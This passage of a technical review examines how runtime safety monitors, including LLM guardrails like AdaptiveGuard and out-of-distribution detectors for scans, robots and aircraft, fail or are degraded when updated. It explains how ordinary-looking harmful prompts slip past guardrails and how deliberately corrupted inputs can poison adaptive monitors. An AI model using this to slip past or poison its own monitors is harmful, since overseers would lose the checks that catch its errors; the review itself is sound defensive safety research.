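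### Harmful content that looks ordinary

Ming and colleagues object to AdaptiveGuard's reliance on an OOD alarm to trigger updates. A false claim about who owns a territory can appear in an everyday question with ordinary wording, so the alarm doesn't go off and the guardrail isn't updated to block such claims. In their tests, AdaptiveGuard's OOD check didn't flag the false territorial claims or the misinformation about physical harm, and the guardrail never adapted to either. On the other four threats, the check flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. To give AdaptiveGuard the best chance on those four, the researchers trained it on all the examples that SESG had written, including those the check hadn't flagged.

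The objection identifies a general limit of using OOD detection to decide when to update. Unfamiliar and harmful are different properties:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | No alarm and no update needed | No alarm, so the guardrail never learns |
| Looks unfamiliar | An alarm, and possibly a wrong update | An alarm and a useful update |

AdaptiveGuard can learn only from the inputs it flags, and unless a person checks those alarms, it can't tell the correct ones from the false ones. The robot studies had a similar limit. Their out-of-distribution check missed many moments when people took over from the robot, though a failure classifier trained on takeovers caught some of those it missed.

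However, SESG's novelty score is itself an OOD score, which compares inputs by meaning with the guardrail's full training data. A conversation about gambling can have ordinary wording and still be far in meaning from anything in that data. The objection therefore applies most strongly to scores that depend mainly on unusual form.

It is less clear whether a score based on meaning solves the problem. Ming and colleagues say that new categories of harm are discovered mainly through customers, and they don't report how many of the 15 threats the novelty score found first. A false claim on a topic that the training data covers could also score as familiar in both form and meaning. Only a check on accepted traffic, such as customer reports or the random reviews described earlier, could then reveal it.

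### What counted as a label, and which studies isolate the update

The systems differ most in what they accept as evidence that the monitor was right or wrong.

| System | What counted as a label | What else changed with the monitor | Comparison with and without the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | The moments before a person took over | The robot's policy | None |
| Sirius-Fleet | Takeovers, and the share of time the robot worked alone | The robot's policy | None |
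| Self-driving monitor | An alarm while the car was driving well | Nothing | Yes, in a simulator |
| Connected vehicles | Known answers in place of an operator's | Nothing during retraining | Yes, after one software update |
| AdaptiveGuard | An OOD flag, presumed to mean an attack | Nothing | Yes, on correctly flagged attacks |
| SESG | Examples confirmed by a security team, then labels on machine-written ones | Nothing | Yes, on the developers' test sets |

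The labels that take the least human time rely on the most assumptions. Labels inferred from good driving or OOD flags take no human time, but the first kind can mark a dangerous scene as safe and the second can mark a harmless prompt as harmful. Takeovers add little work because the person is already there to help, although they reflect one person's judgement. In SESG, a person examines a group of examples instead of each input, so two hours of work produces thousands of labels. If the team misjudged the group, all of those labels would contain the same mistake, which is one reason Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step.

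Once updating has begun, none of these systems sends people a random sample of the inputs that the monitor accepted. The driving monitor comes closest to such a check, because it records driving quality on every image and can detect bad driving that raised no alarm. The others find their misses through visible failures, customer reports or luck, so none of them could enforce a limit on the miss rate like that of Vishwakarma and colleagues.

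Four of the studies isolate the effect of updating the monitor, and updating improved the main measure in all four. But the test conditions were favourable: a simulator, perfect labels, attacks known to be attacks, or threats that the vendor had already identified. The robot studies have the most realistic human involvement, but they can't separate the effect of a better monitor from that of a better robot policy. They could do this by freezing the monitor after round 1 in half of the runs, continuing to update the policy in all of them, and comparing success rates at the same number of takeovers.

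## What can go wrong when a safety monitor is updated?

An update can improve a monitor's average results and still make it worse at catching a particular hazard. It can also distort the labels people use to measure misses, so nobody notices the decline. Most of these failures have a known remedy, but the remedies require more labels, take up reviewers' time or cause extra false alarms.

### Forgetting earlier hazards

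Training a neural network only on recent data changes the weights that hold what it learned earlier, so the network can lose old abilities. Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo (2026) measured this in *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection*, using detectors that look for attacks in records of computer-network traffic. They divided the records into tasks, each with its own kind of normal traffic, and trained the detectors on one task after another. The table gives results for two of the four detectors on the longest sequence, which had 13 tasks. Forgetting is the drop in performance on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

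| What the detector trained on | AUROC, variational autoencoder | Forgetting | AUROC, NeutralAD | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 42.9% | 46.7 | 49.5% | 39.9 |
| New data and stored examples of earlier tasks | 82.6% | 9.5 | 88.3% | 6.2 |
| All data so far | 75.9% | 9.1 | 82.1% | 7.7 |
| One task only, with a separate detector for each | 95.6% | 0 | 94.3% | 0 |

Both detectors ended up no better than guessing when trained only on new data. Replay, which mixes stored examples into the new data, recovered most of the loss. Training on all past data did worse than replay, and Faber and colleagues attribute this to the very different sizes of the tasks. A hospital that kept 5,000 stroke scans and 20 scans of a rare infection could have the same problem unless it gave the infection scans extra weight. The separate detectors had an advantage that a deployed monitor lacks, because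 each input in the experiment came labeled with its task.

These detectors learned from normal traffic, so they forgot earlier normal traffic rather than particular attacks. A monitor that trains on confirmed OOD inputs can forget hazards more directly. ASAT, for example, keeps only the most recent OOD labels to handle change. If it keeps 5,000, about five will be for a disease that makes up one in 1,000 OOD scans. A disease that hasn't appeared for a long time will have none, so the estimated miss rate wouldn't change if the monitor stopped catching it.

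Updates don't always cause forgetting. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) reports that, on photographs of factory products, there was no forgetting with a method that never changes its feature network and little with one that uses replay. When the images changed gradually in colour, further training with replay improved detection on earlier tasks. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) left old detectors unchanged, built a new one for each new category, and had the system choose a detector for every image. It chose correctly for all 10,900 images, which came from 30 industrial and medical categories. The choice would be harder in a hospital where the categories were diseases that look alike on a scan.

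Chae and colleagues also warn that a monitor can show little forgetting and still detect hazards poorly, since one that never caught strokes can't get worse at catching them. The hospital therefore needs confirmed examples of every known hazard so that it can measure a separate miss rate for each one before and after an update.

### Specialising in past OOD inputs

Retraining fits a monitor to past hazards, and the next hazard may look different. This is why ASAT's misses rose more than the threshold-only method's when new OOD images arrived. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, studied this effect by training detectors on normal data and one labelled kind of anomaly, then testing them on other kinds. They compared each detector with a version trained on normal data alone, at the same target false-alarm rate.

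In data on the misuse of radio frequencies, training a detector on labelled examples of one kind of misuse raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but detection of two other kinds fell by more than 50%. With pictures of clothing, where tops were normal and shirts were the labelled anomaly, the detector got better at flagging pullovers but no better, or significantly worse, at flagging items unlike shirts, such as boots. When the labelled anomaly was a sneaker, which looks nothing like a top, detection of sandals, boots and bags improved and detection of the other classes hardly fell. Detection suffered mainly when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data.

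This is a problem for active learning, because selecting examples near the boundary favours such examples. Labelling more kinds of anomaly helps only partly. When Ye, Chen and Zheng used both shirts and sneakers as labelled anomalies, detection improved for most classes but still fell for trousers.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar loss on coloured handwritten digits. A detector trained on a limited subset of the real anomalies reached an AUROC of 75% on the full set, compared with 98% for one trained on unrelated images. But a monitor can also learn too little from its labels. In *AnoOnly* (2023), giving labelled anomalies more influence in training improved detection of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. Detection of unfamiliar kinds got worse only when the experiments combined two ways of increasing that influence. Developers therefore have to choose how much weight to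 give past hazards by testing on hazards left out of training. A hospital could retrain its monitor without any stroke scans, see how many strokes it catches, and repeat this for each disease.

One way to limit specialisation is to draw the boundary from normal data alone. *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) does this, and pushes known anomalies just outside the boundary instead of as far away as possible. Like the usual 95% threshold, such a boundary can't by itself limit the miss rate, because it is set using only normal data.

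The hospital could also keep the original monitor running alongside the updated version and flag a scan if either one flags it. The pair would still catch every hazard the original would have caught. If each version flags 5% of ordinary scans, the pair flags at most 10%.

### Treating a hazard as normal because it has become common

Many monitors learn what is normal from what arrives most often. Suppose a hospital resets its threshold every month so that the monitor flags the lowest-scoring 5% of recent scans. This works while nearly all scans are ordinary. Then a new disease starts to appear in 100 of every 1,000 scans, and all 100 score lower than any ordinary scan. The reset threshold flags only 50 of them, so the monitor misses half the cases, although the old threshold would have caught them all.

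Retraining can make this worse by adding the new scans to the reference data. Self-reinforcing pseudo-labels do this without human involvement, but a rule for handling missing answers can have the same effect. The connected-vehicle system of Weiß and colleagues counts unconfirmed alarms as false. A busy operator is likely to leave many alarms about a daily fault unconfirmed, so the system could learn to accept that fault.

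The remedy is to prevent the monitor from treating an input as safe just because it is common. An input should enter the normal reference data only after a person has confirmed that it is ordinary, and if nobody answers, it should stay unlabeled. A fixed set of trusted ordinary scans also helps, because a disease that has become common still looks unusual compared with scans from before it appeared. This set occasionally needs replacing when scanners or patients change, and people should approve each replacement.

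### Certifying a monitor with labels it has already used

The proven variant of ASAT avoids testing a monitor on its own training inputs by using only labels collected after training. A separate test set also avoids this problem, but only the first time a team uses it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that if a team tests one update after another on the same set, a developer who sees the results can unintentionally fit the next version to accidental patterns in the test data.

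Repeated attempts are a problem even if nobody learns from the results. In the earlier example, a monitor with a true miss rate of 8% had an 18% chance of appearing to meet a 5% limit on 100 OOD scans. If a hospital tested ten such monitors and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 86%. Successive versions of one monitor tend to make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still grow with every attempt.

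Feng, Pennello and colleagues limit the leak by telling the developer only whether each update passed. They also make the test stricter to allow for repeated attempts. With ten updates and a yes-or-no answer after each, a developer's choices could lead to 1,023 different tests. Dividing the permitted error equally among them would make it very hard for even a good update to pass. Their methods account for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, many more good updates passed under these methods, which still controlled the rate of bad approvals.

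Comparing each update only with the version before it allows small losses to add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They simulated medical software that had to avoid both missed cases and false alarms, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each. Every new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each loss is within the tolerance, but after 20 updates the software would be 12.5 points worse on both measures. Both got significantly worse under a policy that compared each version only with the last one. Comparing each version with every version approved so far limited the decline.

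Standard corrections for repeated tests also assume that the data don't change over time, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. A team that updates its monitor because the inputs have changed can't make that assumption.

### An update that no longer matches the model or the fallback

Whether an input is hazardous depends on what the monitored model can handle and on what happens after an alarm. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built a monitor for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They calculated the positions from which the steering system would eventually take the aircraft off the runway, and used them to label 240,000 training images. The monitor learned to flag images taken near the runway's edge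 by day but to accept images from the same position at night, because the runway lights helped the steering network estimate the aircraft's position.

In a preliminary test, they then retrained the steering network on images where it had failed. At least one position that had led to failure became safe, so a monitor trained on the old network's failures would raise a false alarm there. Retraining could also create new failures that the old monitor was not trained to recognise. Similarly, training a hospital's classifier to diagnose strokes changes which inputs its monitor should flag.

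An updated monitor can also stop matching its fallback, the action that follows an alarm. In the aircraft, each flagged image reduces the speed by 0.01 metres per second, so stopping from 5 metres per second takes 500 flagged images. At the 25 images per second the system can process, that is 20 seconds and about 50 metres. If an update delayed alarms by a few seconds, the monitor might do as well as before on a test of single images, but the aircraft could leave the runway before it had slowed enough.

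Teams can prevent such mismatches by treating the model, monitor and fallback as one release. They retest the whole system when any of the three changes, and if the new release fails in use, they return all three to their previous versions.

### Reviewers who tire or trust the system's suggestion

Most of these remedies need correct labels, but the labeling that reveals a monitor's misses is especially monotonous. In the earlier example of random checks, a doctor would see about 99 ordinary scans for every one the monitor missed. After a long run of ordinary scans, the doctor may look less carefully at the next. The doctor may also agree with the monitor more easily if the screen shows that it accepted the scan.

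*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment on such agreement, in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions. Suggestions from a language model didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the model was evaluated against these labels, its F1 score for some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The participants were crowdworkers, and trained doctors may resist suggestions better. The experiment also measured deference rather than fatigue. Still, it shows how a monitor's estimated miss rate could fall because reviewers had started to agree with it.

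A hospital can hide the monitor's score and decision until the doctor has answered, and put flagged and accepted scans in the same queue. It can also limit how long one person reviews scans without a break.

### Why errors on subtle cases matter most

Suppose 1,000 OOD scans arrive, and the monitor flags 920 and accepts 80, so its true miss rate is 8%. Doctors check every accepted scan, so the estimate needs no weighting. They recognise all 920 flagged OOD scans but only half of the 80 accepted ones, and label the other 40 ordinary. Those 40 are left out of both the count of misses and the count of OOD scans. The estimated miss rate is therefore 40/960, or about 4.2%, and the monitor appears to meet a 5% limit.

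The result is very different if the doctors' errors have nothing to do with how subtle a scan is:

| Doctors' errors on OOD scans | Recognised among 920 flagged | Recognised among 80 accepted | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 40 errors, all on accepted scans | 920 | 40 | 4.2% |
| 40 errors, spread evenly | 883 | 77 | 8.0% |
| 500 errors, spread evenly | 460 | 40 | 8.0% |

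Errors spread evenly across the scans shrink both counts in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Even 500 such errors distort the estimate less than 40 concentrated on the accepted scans, although each of the 500 may still harm a patient. Concentrated errors are also more likely in practice, because a lesion faint enough for the monitor to miss is often hard for a doctor to see.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the safety margin allows only for chance. With more labels, the margin narrows around the wrong estimate of 4.2% and makes it look more certain. Yamada and colleagues suggest extending their guarantee to cover label errors in future work.

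A second doctor can reveal some of the errors. If each doctor recognises half of the 80 OOD scans, and their errors are independent, both will recognise about 20 and they will disagree on about 40, which shows that some labels are wrong. The hospital can also use the overlap to estimate the total. The second doctor recognised half of the first doctor's 40 scans, so those 40 are probably about half of all the OOD scans, which gives a total of about 80. But if both doctors miss the same faint lesions, they will recognise the same 40 scans, so they will have no disagreements and the estimate will be only 40.

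A hospital can detect errors that doctors share by planting scans with diagnoses already confirmed another way, such as by biopsy, in the queue without telling the reviewers. Suppose doctors recognise 50 of 100 planted scans. Dividing the 40 misses they found by 50% gives 80, which matches the true rate of 8%. The recognition rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the corrected miss rate lies between roughly 7% and 10%, above the limit.

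The planted scans have to be as subtle as the ones the monitor accepts, or doctors will recognise nearly all of them and the correction will be too small. The hospital also has to leave the planted scans out of its count of real misses. They can't show how well doctors would recognise a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

Doctors can also mislabel ordinary scans as OOD, which makes the monitor look worse than it is. If they recognised all 80 misses but also labelled 100 of the many accepted ordinary scans as OOD, the estimated miss rate would be 180/1,100, or 16.4%. The system would then raise its threshold and send doctors more ordinary scans. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so a believable miss rate doesn't prove that the labels are accurate.

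### Deliberate corruption of the learning data

A monitor that learns from inputs in use can also learn from inputs supplied to mislead it. Research on adaptive anomaly detectors and test-time adaptation has shown this risk. *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers that adapt to degraded photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones. Mixing in inputs that didn't belong to the task lowered average accuracy on the proper photographs from 81.0% to 52.1% for one adaptive method and from 82.2% to 54.8% for another. The original classifier, without adaptation, reached 57.7%. The tests covered both accidental and malicious inputs, but only for classifiers, so the size of the effect on a safety monitor could differ.

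Three kinds of defence limit the damage:

- **Bounded change per update.** A small maximum step gives people time to notice that the monitor is moving in the wrong direction. Gong and colleagues use a related idea, blending new statistics gradually into the old ones.
- **Trusted reference data.** The team checks every update against examples of known origin that the live stream can't alter, and rejects an update that does worse on them.
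- **Limits on any one source's influence.** A cap on how much a single user, site or device can contribute keeps one bad source from dominating the training data.

Gong and colleagues also filter out inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, and keep a memory balanced between classes. Their method reached 80.0% accuracy in the hardest test with unrelated inputs. Without those inputs it reached 82.2%, close to the best alternative's 82.4%, so the protection barely reduced accuracy on clean data. A monitor can't filter out every low-confidence input, because these inputs include many of the hazards it needs to learn about. It has to send some of them to a person instead.

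Bounded steps also slow down necessary changes. With a maximum step of 0.1 a week, the rise from 2.36 to about 4.6 in the earlier bell-curve example would take 23 weeks. A team can reduce the delay by allowing larger steps toward a stricter monitor than toward a more permissive one. Some limit on tightening is still useful, since corrupted data could also make the monitor too strict and cause many false alarms.

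### Why freezing the monitor doesn't remove the risk

A frozen monitor still becomes less safe when the inputs change, even though it can't forget, specialise further or learn from corrupted data. Weiß and colleagues' unchanged monitor got worse after the software update, which they attribute to both false alarms and missed anomalies. In the aircraft study, the monitor did poorly on failures caused by yellow lines on a runway, because none of the runways in its training data had them. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal conclude that such monitors need continual updates as new failures are discovered.

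Freezing a monitor also doesn't prevent a mismatch with a model or fallback that other people keep changing. If nobody checks the inputs that the frozen monitor accepts, its performance can decline unnoticed for as long as it stays in use. A fair test of an update therefore runs the old and new monitors on the same recent inputs. Comparing the new monitor's current miss rate with the old one's rate at launch would mix the effect of the update with changes that would have happened anyway.

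### Stricter and more permissive updates

An update is purely stricter if it flags everything the old monitor flagged and more. An update that accepts anything the old monitor flagged is at least partly more permissive. Moving a threshold does one or the other, but retraining usually does both at once. Suppose a hospital runs an old and a new monitor on 1,000 confirmed OOD scans:

| | New monitor flags | New monitor accepts |
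|---|---|---|
| Old monitor flags | 890 | 30 |
| Old monitor accepts | 60 | 20 |

The update lowers the miss rate from 8% to 5%, but the new monitor accepts 30 scans that the old one caught. If all 30 show the same disease, patients with that disease are now less safe. A team should treat this as a permissive update rather than a stricter one, and look at those 30 scans before using the new monitor. Flagging a scan when either monitor flags it would miss only 20, or 2%, but would raise more false alarms.

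There is a good case for requiring human approval only for changes that loosen the monitor. Vishwakarma and colleagues argue that in medical diagnosis a miss is more serious than a false alarm, because a false alarm only means that an expert reads the scan. Patients could also die while a change that tightens the monitor awaits approval. If five patients a day have a new disease, the monitor misses 30% of them, and approval takes two weeks, then it misses 21 patients during the wait.

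But the argument assumes that the expert has time to read the scan. If a hospital receives 1,000 ordinary scans a day, the stricter threshold in the bell-curve example flags about 740 of them. If its doctors can read only 200 flagged scans a day, the queue grows by at least 540 scans a day, and urgent cases wait with the rest. Tired doctors also make more label errors, which affect the next update. Outside medicine, Faber and colleagues list unnecessary investigations, privacy risks and unfair treatment of people whose behaviour is harmless but unusual. An aircraft that stops on a runway because of a false alarm may block another.

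Feng, Emerson and Simon consider both kinds of mistake. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens none by more than a set tolerance. They describe software that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It missed 13% of cases and raised false alarms on 11% of the others. With a tolerance of 5 points, a stricter version that missed 5% but raised false alarms on 17% would fail. Rejecting it seems too cautious for a safety monitor, but the framework allows a different tolerance for each measure. A hospital could allow up to 10 points more false alarms but no increase in misses.

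The direction of a change is therefore not enough to decide whether it needs approval. Changes that make the monitor more permissive should need approval before they take effect. A monitor can tighten itself immediately, provided the extra alarms stay within a limit the reviewers have agreed they can handle and people examine the change soon afterwards. People also don't have to approve each adjustment separately. The procedure of Vishwakarma and colleagues can lower its threshold after any new label, so people would approve the procedure and the lowest threshold it may use.

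If tightening is automatic but loosening has to wait for a committee, the threshold will tend to climb until the monitor flags almost everything. Active monitoring has the opposite fault, since its thresholds can only become more permissive. A deadline for reviewing each automatic tightening would counter the upward drift. The tightening shouldn't expire at the deadline, because that would make the monitor more permissive without anyone's approval.

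## When is it better to fix the monitor before deployment?

A monitor that is fixed before deployment can't be made worse by learning from its inputs, but it protects only as well as its designers predicted those inputs. Fixing it works best when designers can collect or simulate the out-of-distribution inputs that matter, and when these are so rare in use that labels for updating the monitor would arrive too slowly. If new kinds of input arrive often and people already look at them, it is better to update the monitor after deployment.

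### Comparing and tuning monitors with Monitizer

Ferreira and colleagues recommend starting with a hazard analysis and then testing the monitor against every threat it identifies, because a monitor that catches errors from one threat may miss those from another. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, describe a tool that automates much of the testing:

1. The designer supplies a neural network and its ID data, chooses the kinds of OOD input to catch, and sets a minimum acceptance rate.
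2. The tool creates some OOD inputs by distorting ID data, for example with noise or blur, and takes others from existing datasets.
3. It tries many settings for each of up to 19 monitors and keeps the settings that catch the most of the chosen inputs.
4. It tests the tuned monitors on separate data and reports the result for each kind of OOD input.

A run took between two minutes and almost five hours. In one test, the network recognised handwritten digits, the monitor had to catch everyday photographs as OOD inputs, and the minimum acceptance rate was 70%. The table gives the results for four monitors. The Gaussian monitor models the usual activity inside the network with bell curves, and ODIN uses a refined version of the top-class probability.

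| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Photographs missed (the target) | Japanese characters missed | Noisy digits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29% | 1% | 9% | 71% |
| Energy | 3% | 83% | 69% | 92% |
| ODIN | 17% | 98% | 85% | 81% |
| Boxes | 9% | 100% | 99% | 91% |

The Gaussian monitor caught nearly all the photographs but missed most of the noisy digits. It was also the only one whose false-alarm rate came close to the permitted limit, probably because the random search found no stricter settings for the others. A fair comparison would give all four the same false-alarm rate.

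Azeem and colleagues conclude that no monitor is best for every kind of input, and that tuning for one kind affects the others. Their larger comparison supports this, but some of its scores seem to have the wrong sign. The energy score and the largest raw output are closely related and should have similar AUROC values, but their values add up to 100% on almost every kind of input (82% and 18% on Japanese characters, for example). GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, reached 89% on noisy digits and 0% on colour-inverted ones. A sign error can't explain this difference, because reversing the score would change the results to 11% and 100%.

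The designer also has to decide whether to tune the monitor to detect OOD inputs or to catch the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues found that the monitor that detects OOD inputs best isn't always the best at catching errors.

### Why the best monitor on a benchmark may fail elsewhere

Designers without examples of their own hazards often choose the monitor with the best average performance on public benchmarks, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes.

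*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well benchmark rankings carry over to other datasets and models. It ran seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, using models trained on images and text together. When set to accept 95% of ID inputs, every detector missed more than 80% of OOD inputs on at least one dataset. One detector compares each image with a long list of words for things outside the ID classes. This comparison lowered the miss rate by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on handwritten digits, because the list suited photographs. Changing only the underlying model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings.

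Monitors are also less reliable on kinds of change their designers didn't anticipate. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret and Noël (2023) tested recent detectors on five types of change and found that they detected new classes very well but were inconsistent on the other types. Combining several scores in one statistical model gave more consistent results.

### Training with example outliers

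Designers can also train the classifier on images of things it should not recognise. Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, penalises the classifier for giving any class a high probability on these images. Energy fine-tuning instead widens the gap between the energy scores of ID images and outliers.

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested both on a classifier of apple-leaf diseases. The outliers were 1,600 varied photographs, and the test used three other collections. The table shows AUROC.

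| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, top-class probability | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| An extra class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The gains carried over to kinds of image that were not in training. Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers, but the other two methods used the same labelled outliers, so a designer could choose the extra class. The test was also easier than the hospital's problem, because all the OOD images came from other collections and none showed an apple leaf. A monitor could therefore succeed by recognising leaf photographs. An apple leaf with an unknown disease would be a closer match to the stroke scan.

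Outliers help less when they come from the same source as the ID data. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. If its FPR95 is a miss rate, as is usual, outlier exposure missed 69.2% of the test images and the paper's new method missed 63.6%. But the new method had a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%), so it was better only at some thresholds.

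Outlier training can also harm the classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but significantly reduced accuracy on ID images and on images of known classes taken in changed conditions. Shah, however, saw almost no loss of ID accuracy. A hospital would therefore need to retest the classifier's diagnostic accuracy as well as the monitor.

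### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Designers may not know which outliers to collect. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed using the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives. Their method, WOODS, trains the monitor to flag as many of these inputs as possible while flagging at most 5% of a separate set of known ID inputs and keeping the classifier accurate. If a share π of the mixture is OOD, then

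share of the mixture accepted = (1 − π) × acceptance rate + π × miss rate

The limit on false alarms keeps the monitor from rejecting many more in-distribution inputs, so it can lower the total share of inputs it accepts only by catching more OOD inputs. Suppose it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. If 10% of all inputs are OOD (π = 10%), cutting the miss rate from 80% to 10% lowers the total accepted share from 93.5% to 86.5%. With π = 1%, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.7 points, which chance variation could hide. In the method's proof, the error term for misses grows in proportion to 1/π.

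WOODS is better described as collecting data during use and retraining afterwards. Azeem and colleagues call it active learning at runtime, but no person labels any data.

The experiments also show how much of the gain depends on having seen the right kind of OOD input. The ID data was CIFAR-100, and 10% of each mixture was OOD. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance.

| OOD images in the test | Energy score, no outliers | WOODS, random web images in the mixture | WOODS, the tested kind in the mixture |
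|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 61.4% | 17.9% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 80.6% | 64.2% | 37.9% |
| Average of all five collections | 72.1% | 54.3% | 11.5% |

On average, random web images gave less than a third of the improvement that the right images gave. This gap is the strongest argument for learning from real deployment data, though the training runs also differed in length, which may explain a little of it.

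WOODS can be hard to train. In Shah's apple-leaf test, one of its internal penalties grew without limit and accuracy fell by 20%. Shah stopped this by slowing the adjustment, relaxing the false-alarm limit and capping the penalty. The method then reached an AUROC of 76% to 87%, below both outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning.

Comparisons like these require that training and test outliers come from different datasets. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) enforces this rule because a monitor could otherwise memorise the test sources, which would inflate its results.

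### New classes that people also mistake for known ones

Some OOD inputs get past every monitor currently available. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) collects 655 images that the makers of ImageNet mistakenly labelled as known classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. The researchers tried 21 scores on eight image classifiers, and the best combination missed 64.4% of the images at 95% acceptance. Top methods missed 3.8 times as many of these images as of those in NINCO, an earlier hand-checked set.

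Runtime updating might not solve this, since people had already accepted these images. The researchers couldn't settle 980 of the 2,597 doubtful images they checked, even with image searches and a language model, and a busy reviewer would probably do worse.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Offline design | Runtime updating |
|---|---|---|
| Protection on the first day | As good as the tests were realistic | Full review of every input, or an untested starting monitor |
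| Unforeseen inputs | Caught only if they resemble the tested ones or look unusual anyway | Learned once reviewers have seen enough of them |
| Labelling | Mostly before deployment, and simulation can help | As long as the system is in use |
| Computing on the device | Scoring only | Scoring and storage, plus training unless a server does it |
| Repeating a test | Possible at any time | Possible only with a saved copy of that version |
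| How long a new hazard goes uncorrected | Until the next release | Until enough labels arrive |

Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, point out that safety checks made at design time are hard to extend to unknown environments. But updating a monitor after deployment also makes its earlier tests out of date. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, note that a team must either reassess an adaptive system after every change or have a guarantee for how it adapts.

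Even a fixed monitor gives repeatable results only if the hardware stays the same. When Azeem and colleagues moved their tests from a GPU to a CPU, the AUROC of two distance-based monitors on inverted digits fell from 100% to 12%. The values computed on the two processors differed by at most a millionth, but one step of the calculation magnified the difference. Designers should therefore run the final tests on the device that will run the monitor.

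Runtime updating starts to help only after a new hazard has been discovered, and doesn't by itself make the discovery faster. If two patients a day have a disease that the monitor always misses, random checks of 5% of accepted scans find the first case after about ten days, whether or not the monitor can learn.

### An aircraft that rarely meets OOD inputs

Suppose a fleet uses cameras to help land 1,000 flights a day, and one landing in 10,000 involves OOD conditions, such as unfamiliar runway markings. That is about 37 OOD landings a year. Reviewers can't label images during a landing, so they can only label the recordings afterwards.

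Even if people reviewed every recording, the betting test of Xu and colleagues would need 2.6 years to collect its 94 OOD labels, and the tuned margin of Vishwakarma and colleagues would need 19 years to collect 700. In a simulator, the team could create 230 OOD landings much faster. If the monitor missed none of them, the team would have 90% confidence that the monitor's miss rate on such landings was below 1%. This estimate is only as reliable as the simulation, and it requires independent landings, since frames from one landing resemble each other.

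The tests also have to cover the right conditions. In the aircraft-landing study *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a monitor trained to predict the model's errors did well on normal images but was less effective on corrupted ones. The study suggests first removing images that are clearly OOD, then using the error monitor on the rest.

False alarms are the harder problem. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary landings, it would cause ten needless go-arounds a day, while an OOD landing would occur only once in ten days. Guerin and colleagues' measures account for the fact that a wrong alarm can itself reduce safety. The fleet can measure false alarms quickly because ordinary landings are plentiful. About 30,000 ordinary landings without an alarm, or one month of flights, would show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%.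 Data from use can therefore help the next release even when they provide little information about misses.

Offline design is the better choice here, but different numbers could change that:

- **More OOD landings.** If one landing in 100 were OOD, the fleet would collect 700 labels in 70 days.
- **Safer updates.** Suppose the fixed monitor misses 20% of OOD landings, a good update halves this, and a bad one misses them all for a year before anybody notices. Updating then reduces the expected number of misses only if the chance of a bad update is below about 11%.
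- **Automatic labels.** If another instrument recorded the aircraft's true position, the system could check its own predictions without a reviewer.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use automatic labels of this kind for cars. Their monitor predicts a range for how close the car will come to breaking a safety rule, then compares the range with what happened. After each prediction it adjusts its permitted error rate:

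next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − error)

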